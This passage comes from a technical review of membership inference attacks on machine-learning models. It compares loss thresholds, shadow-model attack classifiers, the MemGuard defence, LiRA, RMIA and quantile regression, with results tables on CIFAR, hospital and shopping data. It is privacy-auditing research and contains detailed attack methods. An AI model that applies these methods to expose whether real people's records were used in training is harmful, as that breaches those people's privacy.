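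Even under the original assumptions, the loss on the record alone may not be enough if the records are connected. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Such a model combines each user's data with that of their contacts, so adding one user to the training data changes the loss on the contacts too. The best attack therefore has to add those changes to the user's own loss.

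The loss can still be a reasonable choice for someone who can only query an ordinary classifier. But an audit that uses only the loss can't rule out a stronger attack by someone who has the model's parameters.

### Where the threshold comes from

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of score. Yeom and colleagues propose using the average training loss as the threshold, since developers sometimes publish it. Jayaraman and colleagues tried this on Purchase-100X, where the average was about 0.0001. The attack flagged 64% of members and 30% of non-members, for an accuracy of 67%. With the same model and score but a threshold of 0.0006, the attack flagged 99% of members and 37% of non-members, for an accuracy of 81%.

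Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by trying every one and reporting the whole ROC curve or the best accuracy. Ye and colleagues object that a real attacker has to commit to one threshold without knowing which records are members. An attacker can find this threshold in four main ways.

An attacker who knows that some records were in the target's training set and others were not can compute their scores and pick the threshold that best separates the two groups. Sablayrolles and colleagues found almost no difference between tuning the threshold on the tested records and tuning it on separate ones, since a single number can hardly overfit. An auditor with the training set has the membership labels this requires, but an outsider would need a leak or a cooperative participant to get them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) therefore calls thresholds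 computed on the target's own data "optimistic".

The attacker can take the threshold from a **shadow model** by computing the scores of its members and non-members and choosing the threshold that works best. In Jayaraman and colleagues' version, the attacker mixes the shadow model's members and non-members in the proportion they expect among the records they want to test, sets a maximum FPR, and picks the threshold that finds the most members within that limit. The attacker can also choose the threshold that gives the highest precision or accuracy. This method takes at least one training run and some knowledge of how the developers trained the target, including any defence they used. The FPR on the target will only approximately match the FPR on the shadow model.

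**Random inputs.** Salem and colleagues' attack needs neither a shadow model nor data from the same source as the target's training data. They query the target with 1,000 meaningless inputs and treat these as non-members. For photos, they give each pixel a random value, and for shopping records, they flip a coin to decide whether the customer bought each product. They then take the largest probability the target outputs for each input and set the threshold so that only 10% of these values exceed it. If random inputs behaved like real non-members, the FPR would be 10%.

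On CIFAR-100, the random inputs behaved much like real non-members, and the attack worked well. It did poorly on some other datasets, such as shopping records divided into ten classes, probably because a customer who buys half of all products at random looks nothing like a real one. The researchers couldn't apply the method to news articles or census records, where it wasn't clear what range to draw the random values from. They also tried fixed thresholds, such as a largest probability of 50%, but found no single number that worked for all datasets.

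Ye and colleagues replace the random inputs with **population data**, which are real records from the same source as the training data. The attacker queries the target with these records and sorts their losses. For an FPR of 1% with 1,000 records, the threshold is about the tenth-smallest loss. The attacker trains nothing, and the threshold is based on the target itself rather than on shadow models that behave similarly. But all or nearly all of the records must be non-members. If many were in the training data, their small losses would make the threshold too strict. A very low FPR also requires many records, since with only 1,000 a threshold for 0.1% depends on a single loss. Ye and colleagues smooth the distribution of losses to reduce this problem.

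*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the same method starting from the record being tested. The attacker computes the percentage of known non-members with a smaller loss than that record. If the percentage is under 1%, the attacker classifies the record as a member at a threshold set for an FPR of 1%.

| Source of the threshold | What the attacker needs | Extra model? | What the attacker can aim for |
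|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | The average training loss or standard error | No | Nothing in particular |
| Labelled records | Some known members and non-members of the target | No | Accuracy, precision or FPR |
| Shadow model | Auxiliary data and a similar training method | Yes | Accuracy, precision or FPR |
| Random inputs | The possible values of each feature | No | A rough FPR |
| Population data | Non-members from the same source as the training data | No | FPR |

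With random inputs or population data, the attacker sees only how the model responds to non-members. The attacker can use these responses to control the FPR, but can't estimate from them how many members the attack will find, and so can't work out which threshold gives the best accuracy or precision.

A threshold on the loss cannot always achieve a low false positive rate (FPR). On Purchase-100X, 959 of 10,000 non-members had a computed loss of exactly zero, so even the strictest threshold that flags any record flags almost 10% of the non-members. An attacker who wants an FPR of 1% has to use another score or treat some records differently from others.

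### A separate threshold for each class

An attacker can set a separate threshold for each class. A model's predictions may have high confidence for nearly every fox but low confidence for many cats, perhaps because its training set contained more foxes. A confidence of 0.9 is then ordinary for a fox but unusual for a cat outside the training set. Song and Mittal took the idea from the shadow attack, which uses one attack classifier per class. They choose each class's threshold using a shadow model.

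They measured the benefit of per-class thresholds on Texas100, a set of hospital records in which the model predicts which of 100 procedures a patient had. The attack was right 64.7% of the time with a single threshold on the confidence, and 67.8% with one threshold per class. They also compared the two approaches using entropy and modified entropy, and on two other models trained to leak less membership information. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points, which they summarise as 1% to 4%. Plain entropy gained the least, at most 1.9 points.

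Jayaraman and colleagues later compared class-specific thresholds on the loss with a single threshold. The highest precision the attack could reach rose from 76% to 92% on their version of the Texas records and from 58% to 93% on a set of news articles. On Purchase-100X it rose only from 73.0% to 73.4%, and the attack then found 0.3% of the members, compared with 95.5% for the single threshold. But the class-specific thresholds also reduced the lowest possible FPR on that dataset from about 10% to 0.1%.

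Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves fewer records to learn each one from, as with separate attack classifiers. When Jayaraman and colleagues did this in Merlin, its highest precision on Purchase-100X fell from 93.4% to 83.1%. They attribute the drop to classes with too few records to give a meaningful threshold.

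## Which kind is more accurate on average?

Researchers who ran both kinds of attack on the same models have mostly found thresholds to be at least as accurate as attack classifiers. The gap was largest when the classifier was not given the record's true class, or when the attacker had not adapted it to a defence. Classifiers that also receive gradients or a history of losses have matched or exceeded the accuracy of thresholds. Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on a balanced test.

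### Graph classifiers

In 2021 Wu and colleagues ran both of their attacks on 28 models that classify graphs. Some of the graphs described proteins, and others were ordinary images converted into graphs. They gave half of each dataset to the target model and half to the attacker, and repeated every experiment 15 times. Their threshold attacker doesn't know the true class, so they computed the loss as if the target's prediction were correct, which makes the membership score equivalent to the largest probability in the score vector.

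The threshold attack had the higher F1 on 21 of the 28 models. On three networks trained on a set of enzymes, its F1 was about 0.85, and the classifier's was about 0.78. The classifier's largest lead was on a GraphSAGE network trained on the graph version of CIFAR-10, where its F1 was 0.860 and the threshold attack's was 0.755. In the longer version of the paper, Wu and colleagues compared threshold attacks that used different scores, and only the one using cross-entropy (the usual loss) beat the classifier in most settings.

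Eleven of the threshold's 21 wins are weak evidence. On four networks of a type called GIN, its F1 was between 0.665 and 0.674, about what an attacker scores on a balanced test by calling every record a member. These scores also varied little between runs (standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.005), as they would if the threshold were so lenient that nearly every graph passed it. They were wins only because the classifier scored lower still, at 0.547 to 0.597. Including these four, the threshold's F1 was 0.69 or lower in eight of its wins, and in three others it led by 0.005 or less. Excluding all eleven leaves ten clear wins against seven losses.

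Even this count is valid only if the two columns of F1 scores are comparable, and they probably aren't. Wu and colleagues don't state what share of the tested graphs were members, or whether they computed F1 for members alone or from averages over both labels. The classifier's scores look like averages, because precision is higher than recall in every row of its detailed results. Averaging precision and recall over members and non-members always produces that pattern on a balanced test if the attack beats guessing, while precision and recall for members alone need not follow it. The threshold scores look like F1 for members alone, because they include 0.000 and 0.011. F1 for members alone is zero whenever the attack finds no members, but an average over both labels could be that low only if nearly every answer were wrong.

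An attack's F1 depends on whether researchers compute it for members alone or from precision and recall averaged over both labels. An attack that flags 95% of members and 80% of non-members has an F1 of 0.69 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. That 0.07 difference is about the same as the threshold attack's median lead in the cases where it scored higher. Averaging also lowers the score for calling everything a member from 0.67 to 0.33. If Wu and colleagues did average the classifier's scores, the classifier could have done better than the threshold attack on the GIN networks.

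Both attackers also lacked the graphs' true classes. The GIN network trained on CIFAR-10 graphs classified 98% of its training data correctly but only 32% of new data. An attacker with the true classes could therefore call every correctly classified graph a member and reach an F1 of about 0.85 on a balanced test. On this network, the threshold attack reached an F1 of 0.757 and the classifier attack reached 0.600.

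### Shopping, hospital and location records

Song and Mittal's threshold attacks used each example's true class. To compare these attacks with attack classifiers, they retrained the target models that other researchers had used and took the classifiers' accuracy from those researchers' reports. The target models were trained on shopping records (Purchase100), hospital records (Texas100), photographs (CIFAR-100) and records of the places people had visited (Location30). Two of the models use Texas100 and differ in training accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two threshold attacks, one on confidence and one on modified entropy, and shows the correctness rule separately.

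| Target model | Attack classifier | Better threshold | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| Texas100, 81% training accuracy | 63.0% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| Texas100, almost 100% training accuracy | 74.0% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Location30 | 81.1% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Location30 with MemGuard | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Texas100 with MemGuard | 50.3% | 74.1% | 74.2% |

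On the undefended models, the classifier was slightly more accurate than the threshold attacks on Purchase100 and three points more accurate on Location30, but about five or six points less accurate on the other datasets. Threshold attacks were also more accurate on two additional image datasets, one of tissue samples and one of cars.

The classifier that beat thresholds on Location30 was trained by an attacker with more information. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tested several attack classifiers, and the one that reached 81.1% learned from 30% of the target's real members and an equal share of the non-members. The best classifier trained on a shadow model reached 73.7%, below the 78.1% that Song and Mittal's attacker achieved with thresholds from a shadow model. The 74.0% on Texas100 also came from the attacker with known members, and the shadow-trained classifiers reached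 at most 69.2%.

These shadow-trained classifiers also had disadvantages. Jia and colleagues trained the Location30 shadow model on 500 records, half as many as the target model was trained on, and gave the classifiers scores in sorted order without the true class. The results favour the threshold for attackers who know no members, but they don't show how well a classifier would do with the same information as the threshold.

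### How MemGuard fools an attack classifier

The largest difference in the table is on Location30 with MemGuard, where the threshold was right 69.1% of the time and the classifier 50.1%. MemGuard is a defence that leaves the target model unchanged and alters its score vectors before users receive them. It exploits the fact that someone who knows how a classifier responds can often find a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

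The target model's owner first trains an attack classifier on the target's outputs for members and known non-members. When a user submits a query, the owner searches for noise that brings this classifier's output to 0.5, a value that favors neither member nor non-member. The noise must leave the predicted class unchanged, and the altered scores must still be probabilities that sum to one. The owner then adds the noise with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set limit. The same query always returns the same vector, so an attacker can't collect several answers and work out which is the original.

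The owner doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, but noise that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. Jia and colleagues made their noise with a neural network, and it also fooled a random forest. On the location data, every attack they tested did no better than guessing when the average distortion was around 0.8. They measured distortion as the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and this sum can be at most 2.

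Suppose the target returns (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for a cat photo from its training set, and MemGuard changes this to (0.62, 0.30, 0.08). The attack classifier's output might fall from 0.88 to 0.5, but the target's predicted class is still "cat". If the target misclassified a non-member dog photo as a cat, MemGuard would preserve that mistake. An attacker who knows the true classes can still see that the first prediction is right and the second is wrong.

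Almost all of the threshold's success against MemGuard comes from whether the target's prediction is correct, because the defence removed nearly everything else that the probabilities reveal about membership. On Location30, the target classified all its training records correctly but only about 61% of new ones. The correctness rule, which guesses that a record is a member if the target classifies it correctly, scored 68.7%, 0.4 points below the better threshold. On Texas100, using the probabilities did not improve on this rule. Thresholds on plain entropy, which ignores the true class, fell to 52.1% and 54.6%.

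The comparison was also uneven because most of the classifiers had learned from unaltered score vectors. Song and Mittal argue that a proper test should assume an attacker who knows the defence, applies it to a shadow model, and uses the altered outputs to set a threshold or train a classifier. Jia and colleagues tested two attackers who expected the noise. One rounded every score to one decimal place, and the other trained the classifier on both original and altered vectors. Song and Mittal say these attacks failed because rounding can't remove large noise and this kind of training works poorly on new records. Neither classifier received the true class, so neither could have learned the correctness rule.

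Song and Mittal found a similar difference with another defence, adversarial regularisation. The developer trains the target model and an attack classifier together and penalises the target whenever the classifier succeeds. On the two defended models, attack classifiers were right 51.6% and 51.0% of the time, while threshold attacks were right 59.5% and 58.6% of the time. Most of the protection that remained seems to come from reduced overfitting. When Song and Mittal instead stopped ordinary training early, at about the same test accuracy, the best threshold attacks scored 59.2% and 59.5%.

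### Image classifiers

Chen and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using five shadow models for the attacks that needed them. Their main target was a ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-100. When the attacker could set thresholds only from shadow models, the modified-entropy attack was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the one-classifier attack of Salem and colleagues and 63.0% for the original attack of Shokri and colleagues.

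The table adds other targets and the correctness rule's score for each, calculated from the model's train-test gap. The thresholds come from shadow models, while Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers in a setting where the auditor may tune attacks with true membership labels. If anything, this difference favours the classifiers.

| Target model | Modified entropy | Classifier of Salem and colleagues | Classifier of Shokri and colleagues | Correctness rule |
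|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 73.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Small four-layer network on CIFAR-100 | 60.3% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Wide network on 100 classes of ImageNet | 56.1% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with DP-SGD | 64.6% | 54.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

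On the five models trained without a defence, the threshold beat the better classifier by about 6 to 9 points. Only one of the classifiers' twelve scores is above that of the correctness rule, a very low standard that needs no probabilities at all. Salem and colleagues' classifier can't apply that rule because it doesn't receive the true class, but Shokri and colleagues' attack trains a separate classifier for each true class and could have learned it. A classifier that gives every record the same answer scores exactly 50.0%. These results show that thresholds are much easier to get right, but they may understate what a carefully trained classifier could do with the same score vectors.

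The same type of attack can also perform very differently on another target, even when both targets use the same collection of images. The true and false positive rates that Shokri and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-100 experiment correspond to an accuracy of 98%, compared with 63.0% here. A classifier's score in one paper therefore isn't a good guide to how it would compare with a threshold in another.

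More classes could help an attack classifier, because each score vector then contains more numbers. When Chen and colleagues retrained the target to sort the CIFAR-100 photographs into broader groups, all but one of the attacks they tested became less accurate, which they attribute to the shorter score vectors. But modified entropy, which depends mostly on the true class's score, lost 7.3 points, almost as much as the 7.5 lost by Salem and colleagues' classifier. The target's train-test gap also narrowed from 38 to 25 points, which alone would have lowered the correctness rule's accuracy by about 6 points, so reduced overfitting explains most of the drop.

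The last row of the table covers DP-SGD, a private version of the usual training algorithm that limits each record's influence on a training step and then adds noise. Here the threshold's lead over the better classifier is only 1.3 points, and both scores are close to the correctness rule's. The difference is too small to trust, because the paper's tables differ from one another by more than that. With the best possible thresholds, modified entropy scores 68.1% against the DP-SGD model in one table and 70.3% in another, and LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is given as both 56.2% and 59.2%.

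Both kinds of attack were much less accurate against fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues took a larger network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. With the best possible thresholds, modified entropy was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 50.0% and 50.1%. For a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, modified entropy scored 51.2% and the classifiers 50.7% and 51.3%, so neither kind had a meaningful advantage.

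Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves weaker traces because it changes the parameters in smaller steps. But a calibrated attack that predicts a separate threshold for each image still detected traces, and was right 72.6% of the time on the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model.

### Why a learned rule can lose to a cut-off

An ideal classifier that receives the score vector and the true class is at least as accurate as a threshold on the loss, because it could compute the loss and apply the same threshold. When a real classifier is less accurate, it either lacks some of this information or has failed to learn a good rule from its training examples.

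When a classifier's input is a raw probability, the useful differences can be tiny. Jayaraman and colleagues tried two loss thresholds on Purchase-100X, corresponding to true-class probabilities of about 0.9999 and 0.9994, and the attack was 14 points more accurate with the second. A small network trained on raw probabilities has to learn to respond sharply to a change in the fourth decimal place, while the logarithm in the loss spreads these values out. An attacker can reduce the problem by giving the classifier the loss or the logarithms of the scores. This supports Sablayrolles and colleagues' argument for thresholding the loss directly.

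A classifier may also learn a useful ranking but set the cut-off between members and non-members in the wrong place. In one machine unlearning experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether each attack could distinguish an original model from one retrained without a random 5% of the training images. The removed images are members for the original model and non-members for the retrained one. Shokri and colleagues' classifier labelled all of them as members on the original model, but also 69% of them on the retrained model. Salem and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 36% on the retrained model and modified entropy mislabelled 27%, while both correctly labelled at least 97% on the original. A stricter cut-off on the classifiers' outputs might have corrected part of the error.

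The amount of shadow data also affects which kind is more accurate. From the same shadow data, an attacker who uses modified entropy estimates one threshold per class, while Shokri and colleagues' attacker trains a neural network per class. One threshold is enough because the attacker assumes that members have lower modified entropy than non-members, which is true of most overfitted models. A classifier has to learn that relationship from examples, but it can also learn others that the threshold attacker never considered.

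### When extra inputs help the classifier

That flexibility is more valuable when the attacker has information that no standard membership score uses. Nasr and colleagues' gradient-based classifier needs access to the target model's parameters. Song and Mittal compared its reported accuracy with that of their own threshold attacks on three undefended models.

| Target model | Classifier with outputs only | Classifier with gradients | Better threshold |
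|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| Texas100 | 63.0% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 74.3% | 73.7% |

Gradients made the classifier 5 to 7 points more accurate on every model. On Texas100 and CIFAR-100, the classifier without gradients was less accurate than the threshold, so most of the improvement only closed that gap, and the classifier finished about half a point ahead. Gradients gave it a clear lead only on Purchase100, where it was 6.3 points ahead. An audit that compared only the classifiers with and without gradients would therefore overestimate how much the parameters reveal beyond the outputs.

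Extra information can also make an attack classifier more accurate, even without access to the target model's parameters. The loss-trajectory attack of Liu and colleagues, for example, trains its classifier on a record's loss at successive stages of an imitated training run. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this attack with LiRA and two other calibrated attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar images. The trajectory classifier had the highest AUC on all three datasets, at 0.635, 0.852 and 0.673, while the best calibrated attack reached 0.608, 0.813 and 0.623.

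Its lead in accuracy was less consistent. It was 1.4 points more accurate than the best calibrated attack on CINIC-10, but 0.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The comparison also omits class-specific thresholds, which were more accurate than LiRA in Chen and colleagues' tests. Still, it shows that a training-based attack can compete with elaborate threshold attacks when its classifier receives more than a single score vector.

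### Attacks of similar accuracy find different members

On CIFAR-10, the four attacks in that comparison were 57% to 60% accurate, but Wang and colleagues found that they don't identify mostly the same members. They compared seven attacks, including the plain loss threshold and the original shadow attack, each set to an FPR of 10%. To measure the overlap between two attacks, they divided the number of members that both found by the number that at least one found. An overlap of 1 means the attacks found exactly the same members.

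Chance affects any attack that trains extra models, so each attack was built in six versions with different random seeds. When the comparison included every member found by at least one version of an attack, the overlap between most pairs of attacks was below 0.4. When it included only members found by all six versions, the overlap was generally below 0.1. Allowing more false positives increased the overlap, since each attack then flagged a larger share of all records.

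Versions of the same attack also gave different answers, with an average overlap below 0.4. The exception was the plain loss threshold, which involves no random training and so gives the same answers every time. For the attacks with a classifier, Wang and colleagues kept the shadow models fixed and retrained only the classifier. Agreement rose by only 8% to 12%, so most of the disagreement remained.

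The attacks find different members partly because they use different information. Wang and colleagues gave the shadow attack's classifier the target model's largest output, its three largest outputs or all ten. The versions using three and ten outputs found many of the same members, while the version using one differed more from both. A less accurate attack can therefore still be worth running in an audit, because it may identify people whom the more accurate one misses.

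Low overlap also makes it useful to combine attacks. For example, two attacks that each flag 30% of members and 10% of non-members are each right 60% of the time on a balanced test. Combining them changes nothing if they flag exactly the same records. But if they flag entirely different ones, an attacker who counts a record as a member when either attack flags it will flag 60% of members and 20% of non-members. This raises accuracy to 70% and leaves precision at 75%.

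Wang and colleagues combined the trajectory classifier with the three calibrated attacks in this way. They used six versions of each attack and tried three rules for merging them. Depending on the rule, an attack flags a record if any version does, if more than half do, or only if all six do. The combination labels the record a member if at least one of the four attacks flags it. The table shows the most accurate result on each dataset.

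| Dataset | Best single attack | Best combination | Versions that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 78.9% | More than half |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 93.5% | All six |
| CINIC-10 | 61.9% | 83.4% | Any one |

Most of the gain came from combining different attacks. On CIFAR-10, merging versions of a single attack raised the best accuracy only from 59.6% to 62.0%, and adding the other attacks raised it to 78.9%. The combinations also identified more members at a low FPR on all three datasets. Using all four attacks worked better than using any subset.

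These gains are more certain for an auditor than for an outside attacker. Wang and colleagues used the true membership labels of the tested records to set the threshold for every version of every attack. An auditor who has the training set can do the same, but an outsider would have to estimate up to 24 thresholds. Because the combined attack labels a record a member if any of the four attacks does, a threshold that is too lenient in any one of them would add false positives.

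## What is gained by training models and then applying a threshold?

A calibrated attack compares the target model's output on a record with the outputs of other models on the same record. Training these other models often improves accuracy only a little, but it can greatly increase the share of members found at a low false positive rate. In one test with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raised that share from about one in a thousand to one in ten.

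### Easy and hard records

A low loss may mean that the target trained on a record, or only that the record is easy. Almost any good image classifier is confident about a sharp photo of a typical ship, even if it didn't train on that photo. A single threshold on the loss can't distinguish this photo from a blurred one that the target has memorised. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the records with the lowest losses include many easy non-members.

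Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each photo's loss in the models trained with it and without it. Photos differed in how high their loss was when they were left out and how low it was when they were included, and a high loss in the first case didn't always mean a low loss in the second. Some unusual photos had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, which makes them easy to identify as members. Other photos were typical, and their loss hardly changed.

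Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the training set to see which records are most exposed. They measured how far apart the results were for models trained with and without each image. The separation was mostly small for ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, larger for photos from another collection, and much larger for photos with random labels. A model would normally label a photo of a frog as a truck only if it had memorised that example.

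Class-specific thresholds solve only part of the problem, because each class contains both easy and hard records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the move from one global threshold to a threshold for each record as a great improvement, and bases its own tests on LiRA, the best-known attack of this type.

### How LiRA works

LiRA asks whether the target's confidence in a record looks more like that of models trained with the record or of models trained without it. The full version, which Carlini and colleagues call the online attack, has four steps:

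1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of the auxiliary data, adding the record to half of the training sets.
2. They query every shadow model with the record and convert the probability p of its true class to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. They fit one normal distribution to the logits from the models trained with the record, and another to those from the models trained without it.
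4. They query the target and divide the likelihood of its logit under the first distribution by the likelihood under the second. If the ratio is above a threshold, they label the record a member.

The logit matters because it roughly follows a normal distribution. The loss does not, and neither do probabilities, which crowd together near 0 and 1. The logit also spreads out high probabilities, turning 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9.

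Suppose the target model gives two records the same confidence, 0.99. The first record is easy, since models trained without it give it an average logit of 4.5. Models trained without the second record give it an average logit of only 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. For simplicity, assume that training on either record raises its average logit to 5 and that all the logit distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

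| | Easy record | Hard record |
|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Average logit without training on the record | 4.5 | 1 |
| Average logit with training on the record | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.93 | About 600 |
| Chance that a model trained without the record is at least this confident | 46% | 0.016% |

If each record had a 50% chance of being a member beforehand, the easy record now has a 48% chance and the hard record a 99.8% chance. A threshold on the loss would classify both records the same way.

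The attacker doesn't need a new set of shadow models for every record. If each model trains on a random half of a large collection, about half of the models will have trained on each record, so the attacker can use the same models to test the whole collection. But the attacker must have the records before training begins. The offline version removes this requirement by training all the shadow models in advance, without the records to be tested. It uses only the "without" distribution and the probability in the table's last row, and labels a record a member if that probability is small enough.

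Fitting a normal distribution also lets the attacker aim for a very low FPR. Ye and colleagues had proposed a similar attack that sets each record's threshold by counting how many shadow models have a smaller loss. With 256 models, the lowest FPR it can aim for is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted distribution can estimate rarer events, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how close the logits are to normal.

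### Which parts of LiRA matter

Carlini and colleagues added LiRA's components to the plain loss threshold one at a time and measured the share of CIFAR-10 members found at an FPR of 0.1%. The plain threshold found none. Using logits and querying altered copies of each photo raised the share only to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Setting a separate threshold for each record, as Sablayrolles and colleagues had proposed, found 1.7%. Adding logits and the normal distributions raised this to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies raised it to 8.4%.

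The copies help because developers often train on altered images as well as the originals. Adding only the mirror image raised the rate from 5.6% to 7.5%. Using 18 versions raised it to 8.4%, and using 162 gave no further gain.

The table compares the full attack with simpler ones on models trained on half of each dataset. The attacks that needed shadow models used 256 of them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, members found at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, members found at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
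|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Class-specific thresholds of Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Per-record thresholds of Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Online LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The attack classifier also used 256 shadow models, but it learned from score vectors pooled across many records, so it could not take into account that a particular record was hard. LiRA's benefit comes from keeping the shadow models' results for each record separate.

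Per-record thresholds were less accurate than the plain loss threshold on both datasets, but they found far more members at the low FPR. An audit that chose between these two attacks by accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, accuracy did improve, from 50.0% with the loss threshold to 65.6% with LiRA. Some sentences are much more predictable than others, which probably makes the effect of training hard to detect with any single threshold.

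### RMIA: comparing a record with other records

LiRA has to estimate both the average and the spread of the logits for each record, which is hard with only a few shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed an attack called RMIA that needs only an average. For a record x, the attacker first computes

r(x) = target's probability for the true class / average probability from the shadow models

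The attacker then computes the same ratio for many population records z (other records from the same source). The membership score is the share of these records for which r(x) / r(z) is at least γ, a number the attacker sets to 1 or slightly more.

Suppose the shadow models' average probabilities for the two records above are 0.989 for the easy one and 0.73 for the hard one. The ratios are then 0.99 / 0.989, or about 1.00, and 0.99 / 0.73, or about 1.36. A population record to which the target gives 0.80 and the shadow models give 0.75 has a ratio of about 1.07, which is higher than the easy record's ratio but lower than the hard record's. If the hard record's ratio is higher than those of 995 out of 1,000 population records, its score is 0.995.

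The comparison shows whether a ratio of 1.36 is unusual for this target. If the target is more confident than the shadow models on all records, the ratios of the population records rise too, and much of the difference cancels out. With γ set to 1, the score is also easy to turn into a decision, since a threshold of 0.99 should give an FPR of about 1%.

Strictly, the average should cover models trained with the record as well as models trained without it. An offline attacker has only models trained without it, so the average for the others must be estimated. Zarifzadeh and colleagues estimate it as a·p + (1 − a), where p is the average without the record and a is a constant. If a were 0.5, the hard record's estimated average would be about 0.87 and its combined average about 0.80. The ratio would then fall from 1.36 to 1.24, still well above the easy record's.

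The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate used above. It gives the share of members each attack found, with the AUC in brackets.

| Shadow models | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% (0.690) | Not possible | 2.1% (0.872) |
| 2 | 1.5% (0.722) | 1.2% (0.846) | 4.9% (0.889) |
| 4 | 2.3% (0.736) | 3.6% (0.878) | 7.1% (0.898) |
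| 127 offline, 254 online | 2.5% (0.758) | 10.9% (0.915) | 11.5% (0.906) |

RMIA has a large advantage with a few shadow models, but its advantage over online LiRA disappears with many. In the last row, the difference in members found is smaller than the variation between target models. More shadow models still help RMIA at the low FPR, even though its AUC barely changes after the first few.

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) likewise attributes RMIA's strength with few shadow models to its comparison with population records. RMIA doesn't need very many of these records. In a test on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.683 with 2,500 records and 0.692 with 25,000.

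Offline LiRA did much worse here than in the original tests, where it found at most a fifth fewer members than the online version. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used the original code, and they note that two earlier papers, one co-written by Shokri, also reported weaker results. Offline LiRA is therefore a less dependable substitute for the online attack than its first results suggested.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* also uses few models, which it trains to copy the target's outputs. These models show how a model like the target treats non-members. The attacker then continues training them on selected auxiliary records. The resulting changes in confidence, on records similar to the one being tested, replace the missing "with" distribution. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos, the attack found more than nine times as many members as the strongest earlier offline attack at an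 FPR of 0.001%.

### Quantile regression: predicting the threshold

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2023) sets a threshold for each record without any shadow models. The attacker queries the target model with known non-members and records its confidence score for each. The attacker then trains a second model to predict, for any given record, the score that only a small share of similar non-members would exceed. If the target's actual score is above the prediction, the attacker labels the record a member.

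For an FPR of α, the second model learns by minimising the pinball loss:

- If the prediction is too high, the loss is α times the error.
- If the prediction is too low, the loss is (1 − α) times the error.

With α at 1%, the loss is 0.99 for a prediction that is one unit too low and 0.01 for one that is one unit too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is high enough that only about 1% of non-members' scores exceed it. An ordinary regression would predict the average score, and using that average as the threshold would flag roughly half of the non-members.

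Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack has an FPR of exactly α if the second model fully minimises the pinball loss over the population and can shift all its predictions up or down by a constant. This rate is an average over all non-members and may differ between them. A more flexible model can also guarantee an FPR of α within chosen groups, such as classes.

The attack tries to predict a record's difficulty from its content, whereas LiRA measures it by training models with and without the record. Prediction works only if the attacker has enough examples to learn what makes a record difficult. The table shows the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%, calculated from the precision that Bertran and colleagues report for equal numbers of members and non-members.

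| Dataset | One threshold for all records | LiRA with 8 shadow models | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.19% | 9.7% | 0.59% |
| ImageNet | 0.09% | 7.8% | 28% |

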